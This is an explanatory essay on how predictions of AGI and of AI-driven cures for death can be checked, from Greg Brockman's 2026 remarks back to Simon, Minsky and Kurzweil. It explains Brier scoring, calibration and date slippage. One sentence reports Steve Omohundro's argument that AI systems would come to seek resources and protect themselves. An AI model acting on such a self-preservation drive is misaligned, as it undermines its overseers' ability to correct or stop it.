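# Predictions that AI will soon end death or transform the world, and how they have been checked year after year

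## The claims, and what it takes to check one

For about seventy years, people have predicted dates by which artificial intelligence (AI) would match humans at intellectual work. For at least twenty-five, some have predicted dates for the end of ageing. These predictions come from researchers, inventors, investors and, increasingly, the heads of the companies that build AI systems. A smaller group of people has gone back to grade them, mostly with simple tools that weather forecasters and survey researchers had already developed for other purposes. Grading is usually difficult because few of the predictions are worded so that anyone could mark them right or wrong.

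Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made a typical claim about disease and death on Wednesday 4 November 2026. He was speaking at WSJ Tech, a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, in a session called "OpenAI's Race to Scale". The journalist Keach Hagey interviewed him, according to Infobae's *OpenAI ya vende más a empresas que a usuarios* (2026). Maxwell Zeff's article for the Journal, which also ran as Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, covered revenue, coding tools and a stock-market listing but not medicine. Reuters also left out medicine in the story that became The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). The fullest wording of Brockman's remarks on disease and death comes from a clip that the account Fireside Alpha posted on X, and whose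 text appears in Pplware's *E se a morte passasse a ser uma escolha?* (2026).

In that clip, Brockman grants that cures have become "a trope in this field". He then predicts "real significant strides and impacts on biology, health, and curing of diseases" within a year to a year and a half. He also speaks of "even just thinking about death becoming a choice", in a sentence that does not quite parse, and adds, "All of this is possible." He cautions that "it's gonna take time to really deliver on the full impacts".

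The remarks changed as news outlets reported them. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) printed both without the caveat. The headline of Spider's Web's *Prezes ChatGPT mówi o długowieczności. "Śmierć stanie się wyborem"* (2026) turned "possible" into "death will become a choice". IT之家's *OpenAI 总裁布罗克曼：AI 或将能让死亡成为一种选择* (2026) opens with the idea that AI might bring some form of immortality in the near future, a rough date that Brockman had not given. In the Spanish translation in Semana's *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA* (2026), merely thinking about death becomes a choice. Anyone grading the prediction in 2028 would therefore do better to start from the clip.

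Even the clip contains two very different kinds of claim. The claim about strides in curing disease has a time frame of twelve to eighteen months, which runs out between 4 November 2027 and 4 May 2028 if counted from the day of the interview, but it has no clear standard for what counts as strides. In May 2028, a defender of Brockman will be able to point to a promising paper and a critic to people still dying of cancer, and both will be reading him fairly. His caveat makes the claim even harder to check, because anything that hasn't appeared by then may belong to the "full impacts" that he expected to take longer.

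The claim about death, which made the headlines, has no date. Semana noted that Brockman did not say how or when it could happen. Even if everyone alive today has died by 2150, he could still be right that it was possible for death to become a choice, so no observation in any particular year could count against him. There is nothing wrong with saying what one thinks is possible, but a claim of this kind can never be recorded as a hit or a miss.

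### Two families of claim

Brockman's remarks about disease and death are among the predictions that ageing or disease will end. The most common technical term in these predictions is *longevity escape velocity*, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. From then on, people would, on average, stop getting closer to death. According to TechSpot, the futurist Peter Diamandis said in 2025 that the trick is to avoid dying "from something stupid" before 2030, after which a combination of technologies led by AI would bring escape velocity within reach. Elon Musk told Diamandis in January 2026 that extending life is a solvable problem. He reasoned that all parts of the body age in step, so some clock must be keeping them together, and a clock can be changed. On 30 October he added that an age of longevity was coming, according to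 IT之家. Diamandis's prediction can be checked after 2030, but Musk gave no date in these statements.

Some people apparently act on such predictions. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, claimed in October that many AI researchers are so sure a cure for cancer is coming that they have taken up smoking. TechSpot reports that he called this a kind of mass psychosis. His claim is one executive's anecdote and may well be exaggerated.

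The other family of claims concerns AI itself, usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects about eight. Its own definition, which is close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter, is systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other writers require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, which is much harder than matching an ordinary worker. A group around the researcher Dan Hendrycks drew on the psychology of intelligence to divide human cognition into ten domains, and gave each AI system a percentage score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model,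 scored 57%.

Survey researchers prefer the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), but its meaning also varies. In an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys by the research group AI Impacts used the same name for unaided machines that can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Differences in wording can change forecasts by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for HLMI (the year by which they gave it a 50% chance) was 2047, while their median date for the "full automation of labor", which many readers would take to be the same event, was 2116.

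*Transformative change* means change on the scale of the industrial revolution. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes change on that scale. A machine that met most definitions of AGI but sat unused in a laboratory would therefore not be transformative by his definition.

Brockman has made such claims too. In April 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI." He gave no date and no definition. *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), reports a later interview, recorded before the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In it he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would perhaps cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in some sense the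 AGI era had already begun. This later prediction is odd to grade because part of its window had already passed when he made it, and because it concerns public opinion. A poll could perhaps check it, but only if people agreed on whom to ask and what the question should mean by AGI.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some quarrels over dates go away once it is clear what each side is dating. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

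- **Capability:** a system with the ability in question exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Deployment:** people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working, though the broad effects have yet to appear.
- **Societal transformation:** the effects begin to show at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

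They observe that computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast how much it will change the world. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

How long the gaps last is a separate dispute. When American factories electrified, gains in productivity across the sector came two to four decades after the first adopters. Software moves faster, and Sarma and colleagues set against the factories the fact that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Neither example settles much. A hundred million people trying a chatbot is deployment of a shallow sort, and the factory owners had to rebuild their factories, which the buyers of a cloud service do not. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, as its four authors disclose, and they checked and revised it.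 For a set of distinctions this hardly matters. It might for a number.)

The scheme was meant for AGI, but it fits medicine at least as well. An AI system has the capability if it proposes a molecule that would in fact cure a disease. Deployment comes when doctors prescribe the drug, after trials and a regulator's approval, and transformation would show up in death rates. In Brockman's sentence, "impacts on biology" could mean a laboratory result, while "curing of diseases" requires patients, yet he gave everything in it a single window of twelve to eighteen months. IT之家 also ran the stages together when it defended him. It listed AI systems that write new genetic code and others that propose candidate drugs, and concluded that his view about death had some basis. Those are early capabilities, whereas making death a choice would be about as complete a transformation as one can imagine, and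 most of the dispute is about the gap between them.

### The parts of a checkable forecast

A forecast that other people can check has five parts: an *event*, a *date*, a *probability*, a *resolution criterion*, and a *judge*. The resolution criterion is the observation, fixed in advance, that settles whether the event happened.

What would prove a dated prediction wrong depends on the kind of date it gives. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 is wrong only if 2030 ends without it. A no-earlier-than prediction, the form that sceptics favour, is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. A median date is a weaker claim than either. A forecaster whose median is 2030 gives an even chance that the event will come later, so if it hasn't happened by 2031, that is at most weak evidence against the forecast.

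Public speakers leave out the probability more often than any other part of a prediction. Brockman said "I think that you're gonna see" strides in the next year or so, which might mean he was 60% confident or 95% confident. That difference has a large effect on how the prediction is scored.

As for the criterion, here is one that would make the dated half of his remarks checkable:

> Between 5 November 2026 and 4 May 2028, a peer-reviewed journal publishes a randomised controlled trial in which a new treatment meets its main pre-registered goal for how long patients live or how well they function. In an earlier publication, the treatment's developers credit an AI system with proposing its biological target or its molecule.

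Three clinical trial specialists with no stake in an AI or drug company could serve as judges, as long as someone appoints them before the results come in.

The criterion is lenient, because one modest drug for one disease would satisfy it, while Brockman spoke of strides in the plural and of curing. It is also strict, because it doesn't count better diagnosis or a discovery in basic biology, either of which he may have had in mind. Eighteen months is very short for taking a molecule from a first idea through a randomised trial, so work on any treatment that passes will almost certainly have started well before he spoke, with older software. But he based his confidence on the present generation of systems, "these models that are solving these unsolved problems", so a success by May 2028 would be little evidence about the models he was praising.

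One could lower the bar to a discovery that an independent laboratory has confirmed. That would test the current models more fairly, but only at the stage of capability, and it would no longer test the claim about "curing". It is probably best to write down both criteria and report both results. Brockman has agreed to neither, and he could fairly object that a criterion written by someone else misreads his words. If he accepted one in 2026, he would have no fair objection to it in 2028, so the agreement needs to come first.

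Forecasting platforms, websites where many people give probabilities for future events, also lose some of a question's meaning when they make it exact. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform can't settle a question like "reaching AGI", so its staff must replace it with a list of concrete tests. The list is narrower than the idea and therefore easier to satisfy, and they conclude that for this reason alone platforms probably give earlier dates for AGI than surveys do. The tests can also become less meaningful over time. Models often reach the ceiling on leading benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare them, within two years, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. A model might therefore meet a criterion written around a benchmark in 2020 while being much less capable than the criterion's author intended.

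The choice of judge matters most when a prediction is loosely worded. Almost anyone will reach the same verdict on a tight criterion, but the verdict on "real significant strides" depends on who is judging. The president of a company that hopes to sell shares to the public in 2027 is a poor choice, and so is a columnist who has already decided that it is all hype.

### Scoring a forecast

Once an event has resolved, the standard way to grade a probability is the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Take the stated probability *p*, and let the outcome *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared gap:

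(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.9², or 0.81, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.04. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.64 respectively. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for knowing nothing.

Squaring the gap has a purpose. Suppose that the true chance of an event is *q*. The score a forecaster should expect from stating *p* is then *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to

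(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Nobody can change the second term, which is the luck in the event. The first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to state the probability one actually believes. Overstating or understating one's confidence does not help on average.

The score needs careful interpretation because it depends on which questions people answer. Suppose one of ten bold predictions about technology comes true. An enthusiast who gave each a 90% chance averages 0.73. A cynic who gave each a zero chance averages 0.10, far better than the score for knowing nothing, just by saying no every time. If the predictions had been about a fast-advancing technology and nine had come true, the enthusiast would have scored better than the cynic, though neither would have known any more. Scores are meaningful when different people have answered the same questions and couldn't do well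 by giving the same answer to all of them.

*Calibration* is a different property, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. To measure it, one gathers all the occasions on which a forecaster said 90% and counts how many of the events happened, then does the same at 80% and each lower level. If about nine in ten of the 90% events happened, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. This method requires many forecasts. If a forecaster said 90% twenty times and only fifteen of the events happened, there is reason to suspect poor calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster facing independent events would get fifteen or fewer only about 4% of the time. If she said 90% once and the event didn't happen, that is only weak evidence about her calibration, because the same thing would happen to a perfectly calibrated forecaster one time in ten.

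A forecast of an event that has not occurred, and whose deadline has not passed, can't be scored yet, because there is no outcome to put into the formula and no group of similar cases to count. If a researcher gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, nobody can tell today whether that number is well calibrated, and the outcome in 2035 will be only one data point. In practice, people look at the forecaster's record on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues say that the forecasting platform Metaculus has a good record of calibration on the questions that have resolved, but that a record on well-specified, short-term questions guarantees nothing about an unprecedented event. Experts on AI are in no better position, since none of them has a track record on AGI either.

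That seems right, though one can take it too far. If someone has repeatedly been wrong about what AI systems would do *next year*, we have a reason to discount what he says about 2040. Until the predicted date, we can check only intermediate milestones, which are a poor substitute for the predicted outcome.

### Dates that move

While a prediction is still open, we can also measure whether its author keeps changing the date. *Slippage* is the number of years a predicted date moves later, divided by the number of years between the two predictions. Suppose a forecaster said in 2010 that an event would happen in 2030, and in 2020 said 2035. The date moved five years in ten, so the slippage is 0.5, and the wait shrank from twenty years to fifteen.

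If slippage is *s*, each calendar year shortens the remaining wait by 1 − *s* years. At *s* = 0 the forecaster has kept the original date. At *s* = 1 the date moves a year later every year, so the wait stays the same. Above 1 the wait grows, and a negative value means that the forecaster has moved the date earlier. If slippage is constant and below 1, a wait of *R* years takes *R*/(1 − *s*) years to run out. The forecaster in the example would wait forty years instead of twenty if his slippage stayed the same, and two hundred if it were 0.9.

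People often accuse AI forecasters of a slippage of 1, meaning that the predicted date moves back a year for every year that passes, though they generally don't use the term. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in which forecasters tended to put AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, but add that the data were limited. The forecasters were also mostly different people in different decades, so the pattern describes them as a group and may not hold for any one of them. TechSpot's writer, Rob Thubron, makes a similar charge about medical promises, saying that huge breakthroughs have been 12 to 18 months away ever since ChatGPT launched. If he is right, that would be a slippage of 1 over four years, but he lists no earlier examples, and without dated quotations his claim remains an impression.

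A single revision proves little. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, a slippage of −13, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate from that. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and a good forecaster should respond to news that significant. One who never moved a date would be more worrying. Part of any single shift may also be noise from a different sample of respondents or a slightly different question.

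A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that a forecaster's first date was too early or too late, and that he is correcting it more slowly than the evidence warrants. If he is using all the information he has, he should not be able to predict which way his next revision will go, because if he could, he should make that revision now. His revisions should therefore look something like a random walk, with some moving the date earlier and some later. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, six in a row would go in the same direction about 3% of the time.

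Critics of AI forecasts tend to miss that an honest forecaster's date moves later just because the event has not happened yet. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has a steady 6.7% chance of happening each year, which puts her median date ten years away. If a year passes without the event and she learns nothing else, her median date is still ten years away. It has moved one year later in one year, a slippage of exactly 1, though she has made no mistake. Someone who thinks the event is equally likely at any moment in the next twenty years will correctly show a slippage of about 0.5 after the first uneventful year. Some drift is therefore expected, and we see it so often because nobody asks for a new forecast of something that has already happened.

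A fairer test uses the forecaster's own odds. He gives each median date a 50% chance of passing without the event. If he predicts 2030, then 2035 once 2030 has passed, then 2040 once 2035 has passed, his own odds give a one in eight chance that all three dates pass without the event. For five dates, the chance is one in thirty-two. After five misses, he may have been unlucky, but it is more likely that his dates were too early all along. The same test applies to the forecaster who gives a steady 6.7% chance each year. The drift in her median date after one year was not evidence of error, but after fifty years she too will have missed five medians.

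The test needs independent evidence, but forecasters draw on much of the same information. When a hundred researchers all move their dates after the same model release, that is closer to one revision than to a hundred. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI in the past five years. They take this agreement as strengthening the signal, but it does so by less than it appears to, because much the same events drove all three shifts. A run of revisions towards earlier dates is still as much evidence of bias as a run towards later ones. Here, the bias would be that forecasters five years ago expected AGI too late.

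## Public predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2012

On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon told his audience what computers would do within ten years. He had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and the two men were among the founders of AI research. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, put the speech into print, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts. They made four predictions:

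1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

The ten years ended in November 1967. No computer was close to winning the chess title by then. A computer in effect won it in 1997, forty years after the speech, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. By 1967 no computer had produced an important new theorem either, and most psychologists were not writing programs. The third prediction, about music, is harder to grade. Simon said in the speech that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the manner of Palestrina, and that a competent judge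 found the results interesting. Depending on how strict the standard was, the prediction could have counted as met almost at once or as unmet for decades.

In another famous and bolder sentence, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many of the original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which puts its deadline in 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon added that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face.

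That context softens the claim less than it seems to. People can have a comparative advantage in a task even if a machine does it better, as long as the machine's lead is larger in other tasks. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do everything by 1980 and that employers would still hire people to drive bulldozers. His prediction about capability was wrong. By 1980 many AI researchers had turned from general problem solving to expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The first commercially successful expert system configured customers' orders for a computer manufacturer.

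The mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges and odds, which few others did. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date and estimated the cost at roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an *ultraintelligent machine*, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

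By 2004, the latest of those dates, computers played better chess than any person but could not match people across most other intellectual work. If we treat Good's dates as referring to one event, which is only roughly true, his prediction moved from 1978 to 1994 in eight years. That is a slippage of 2, or two years for each year that passed, and his wait grew from sixteen years to twenty-four. His 1965 statement was a milder error. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, his Brier score is about 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have received for a 50% forecast.

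### The quotation that Minsky denied

Critics of AI often quote Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field. In *Life* magazine of 20 November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky predicted "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by November 1978 at the latest. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Darrach wrote that other researchers commonly estimated fifteen years.

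Minsky may well never have said it. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and called it made up in an interview published in 1997. He had an obvious interest in denying it, but Darrach is a poor witness. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelt the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and described it as able to roam the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, recalled that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

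Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty-five to thirty years, the prediction should have come true between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

In the 1997 interview, Minsky said he had really shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. That range is so wide that almost no outcome could prove it wrong. The earliest version of this estimate that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, after the first disappointments.

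### What the rest of the field expected

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives the number of respondents as 63, while Muehlhauser gives it as 67. Michie asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% answered within twenty years, 32% between twenty and fifty, and 42% more than fifty. AI Impacts gives the median as fifty years, but respondents apparently could not choose a figure between twenty and fifty, so the middle respondent could have meant any year from 1992 to 2022. Respondents apparently weren't asked how confident they were.

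Even so, these researchers were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. The 27% were wrong. The 42%, the largest group, in effect predicted that human-level AI would not arrive before 2022, and on most definitions they were right. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, fell far short of human level on the Hendrycks group's scale.

Some prominent people had doubts even earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

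From about 1973 until the early 1990s, few experts publicly predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades, contrary to the popular story that they have promised it every year since the 1950s. A later search for published forecasts found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated trends in computing power, and two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI was widely hyped in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was mainly about expert systems. Senior researchers were already worried about it, and on a 1984 panel they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues what would follow if they oversold their work again.

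### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

The Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They collected 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used those 95 to examine whether expertise improved predictions.

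Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median date for a group of experts. He left dates for partial or superhuman AI unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he also disclosed that the set includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by. He released a copy without his estimates and encouraged others to make their own.

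Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by non-experts such as journalists and amateurs. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts, and that recent forecasts probably had the same flaws as the failed ones.

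Part of the cluster may come from the midpoint rule, which turns "within forty years" into a forecast of twenty years if the phrase counts as a range. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* makes a similar point with "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", which mean nearly the same thing but could be recorded as forecasts fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They estimated the life expectancy of the people who made 55 predictions and subtracted it from the predicted dates. If the law held, the differences would cluster around zero, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of it. They did not say how many would be that close by chance. If predictions were spread evenly over fifty years, an eleven-year window would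 also contain 22% of them, so there is no sign of clustering.

AI Impacts used forecasters' ages to test the same question. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, and the correlation between age and predicted wait should be clearly negative. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

That figure comes from a cleaned version of the data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that weren't about general AI, and added some that were missing. This left 65 predictions. Only six were made before 1980, and all six gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. The probability of that happening by chance is (½)⁶, or 1.6%, so the early forecasters probably were unusually optimistic as a group. Predictions made before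 and after 2000 gave similar waits.

AI Impacts also found an error in the argument from failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and that it still hasn't arrived at the end of 2010. All three of the 1980 predictions have failed, but only two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of the failures are therefore ten-year predictions and only a sixth are thirty-year ones, even though people made the same predictions each time. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set. If the timelines look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala reported, then later forecasters must have been predicting differently from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. However, the resemblance is weak evidence for any conclusion because there were only 15 failed predictions.

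The claim that no group stood out also depends on how one divides the experts. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The difference probably reflects who chooses to work on AGI, and it doesn't show which group is right.

AI Impacts estimates that public statements also gave dates around a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, though this is based on seven rough comparisons. The survey date was later in three of them, by 7, 11 and 23 years. It fell within the range of the public statements in another three, and was two years earlier in one. Such a tendency would be unsurprising, since people with a startling date have more reason to announce it.

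The 65 predictions are also not a good cross-section of opinion. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of them to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Searching other networks might have turned up quite different dates.

### Which predictions deserved trust

The quality of a prediction's reasoning may be a better guide than the predictor's credentials. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) looked for signs that a prediction is reliable and checked five well-known predictions for them. Research on expertise suggests that experts judge well when a task is repeated, can be broken into parts and gives quick feedback, but someone predicting the first human-level AI gets almost no feedback.

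They also distinguish *grind*, where more work and money will reliably get the job done, from *insight*, where someone must have a new idea. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when an open mathematical conjecture will be proved. Many forecasters extrapolate when computing power will match the brain's and predict AI for that year. That works only if AI needs no new ideas, an assumption they often don't justify.

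The first case was the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave AI its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM thought that ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues say this would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its time, because the four men knew computers at first hand, had split the problem into sensible parts, and had solved hard problems before by starting from simple models. They badly misjudged the difficulty, partly because they assumed that machines would find it easy to do what people do easily, such as understanding English. "Very wrong" is still a harsh verdict on the proposal itself, since a lenient judge could find a significant advance on one of those problems.

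Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, he described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty, and he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade too. He argued that the programs of the day could not handle ambiguity or context as people do. He was largely right, and for the right reasons, but he went too far in suggesting that computers might be near their limit and that nothing could yet be done directly towards intelligent machines. Muehlhauser partly defends him, because by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with 1960s methods.

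In two other cases, the authors had to work out what the prediction was. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, that a program could converse perfectly without understanding anything, puts no limit on what machines can do. But his remarks about the AI of 1980 imply that its symbol-based methods would stall, and they did. Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would come to seek resources and protect themselves. The authors consider it nearly certain that this *could* happen, but think the claim that it very likely *would* needs further assumptions. (The fifth case, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, has prompted a long argument about grading.)

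Every sign available at the time suggested that the Dartmouth predictions would prove more accurate than Dreyfus's, so Armstrong and colleagues accept that their tests provide only weak evidence. They also conclude that all the predictors were overconfident and that explicit models did better than intuition alone. The second conclusion is harder to accept than the first, because five cases chosen for their fame are weak evidence for comparing methods.

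### What the misses are evidence for

The record gives good reason to ignore a confident date that comes with no supporting model. Part of the reason is that when experts' dates differ by fifty years, most of them must be far off, whichever year turns out to be right. A reader in 2012 who heard that some expert expected AI in twenty years learned very little about when it would arrive.

It is a different matter to conclude that AI must be far off, or impossible. If AI arrives in 2040, every prediction for 1978 or 1994 fails. If it never arrives, the same predictions fail in the same way. In symbols, for any year *T*,

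P(no AI by *T* | AI arrives after *T*) = P(no AI by *T* | AI never arrives) = 1

so the failures cannot favour one over the other. Suppose that in 1960 someone gave a 40% chance to AI by the end of 2000, 40% to a later date and 20% to never. When 2000 ended without it, she should have moved to 67% for later and 33% for never. Both went up, and the odds between them stayed at two to one. Chess shows how this can play out. In 1987 a sceptic could have pointed to thirty years in which no computer had taken the title that Simon promised, and Deep Blue was ten years away.

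A long wait would suggest a hard problem if every year had the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from complete ignorance of that chance, puts the probability of success in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years of failure. After the 55 years from 1957 to 2011, that is 1 in 57, or under 2%. But the rule counts 1957 and 2011 as equally good attempts, even though computers had become much faster. A Samsung phone from 2015 was about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 that Minsky was relying on. If human-level AI needs anything like that much computing power, the failures of the 1960s are almost no evidence of how hard the problem is for later machines.

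## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions and why their graders disagree

Most early forecasters gave only one or two dates. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published well over a hundred dated predictions in one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He had already built a scanner that could read any typeface and a machine that read aloud to blind people, so he knew some of the technology at first hand. His record is an unusually good test of bold predictions about computers, and Armstrong and colleagues made him one of their five case studies. But the people who have graded his predictions disagree widely, with scores ranging from 7% to 94%.

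Kurzweil bases his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He thinks that once a technology deals in information, the amount of it that a dollar buys grows exponentially. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) tracks computing per dollar through 110 years, two world wars and the Great Depression, and finds smooth growth throughout. But the predictions that people grade are mostly about the products that would result and how many people would use them.

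### The grades for 2009

Kurzweil graded himself twice in 2010. In January the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed, and Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Together these make 102 of the 108, or 94%. He rated three others partially correct, two about ten years off, and one wrong, which he said was a joke. The science journalist John Rennie reported these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010).

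By October, Kurzweil was counting 147 predictions from the same book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, which is the 86% that his admirers quote. His score had dropped eight points in nine months, mainly because he had found more predictions that were only partially correct.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, gave 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself.

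### The grades for 2019

Seven years later, Armstrong repeated the exercise with more people in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). This time he sent out 105 statements in random order, and volunteers marked each one from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". He told them to judge only whether a statement was accurate and to ignore how specific or trivial it was.

He also told them to ignore the effects of covid. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but true for a while in 2020. If the deadline had been a year later, lockdowns might have made both predictions correct for reasons unrelated to his theory.

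Thirty-four assessors returned 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them marked all 105 statements. About 12% of the judgements were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". (Rounding brings the total to 101%.)

Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the marks for each statement. This would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the marks were spread evenly from 1 to 5, and 2 if half the assessors said "true" and the other half "false". The average was 0.97, so the assessors agreed moderately well. The most divisive statement scored 1.7. Its truth depended on the words "everywhere" and "rarely an issue", which people can interpret very differently.

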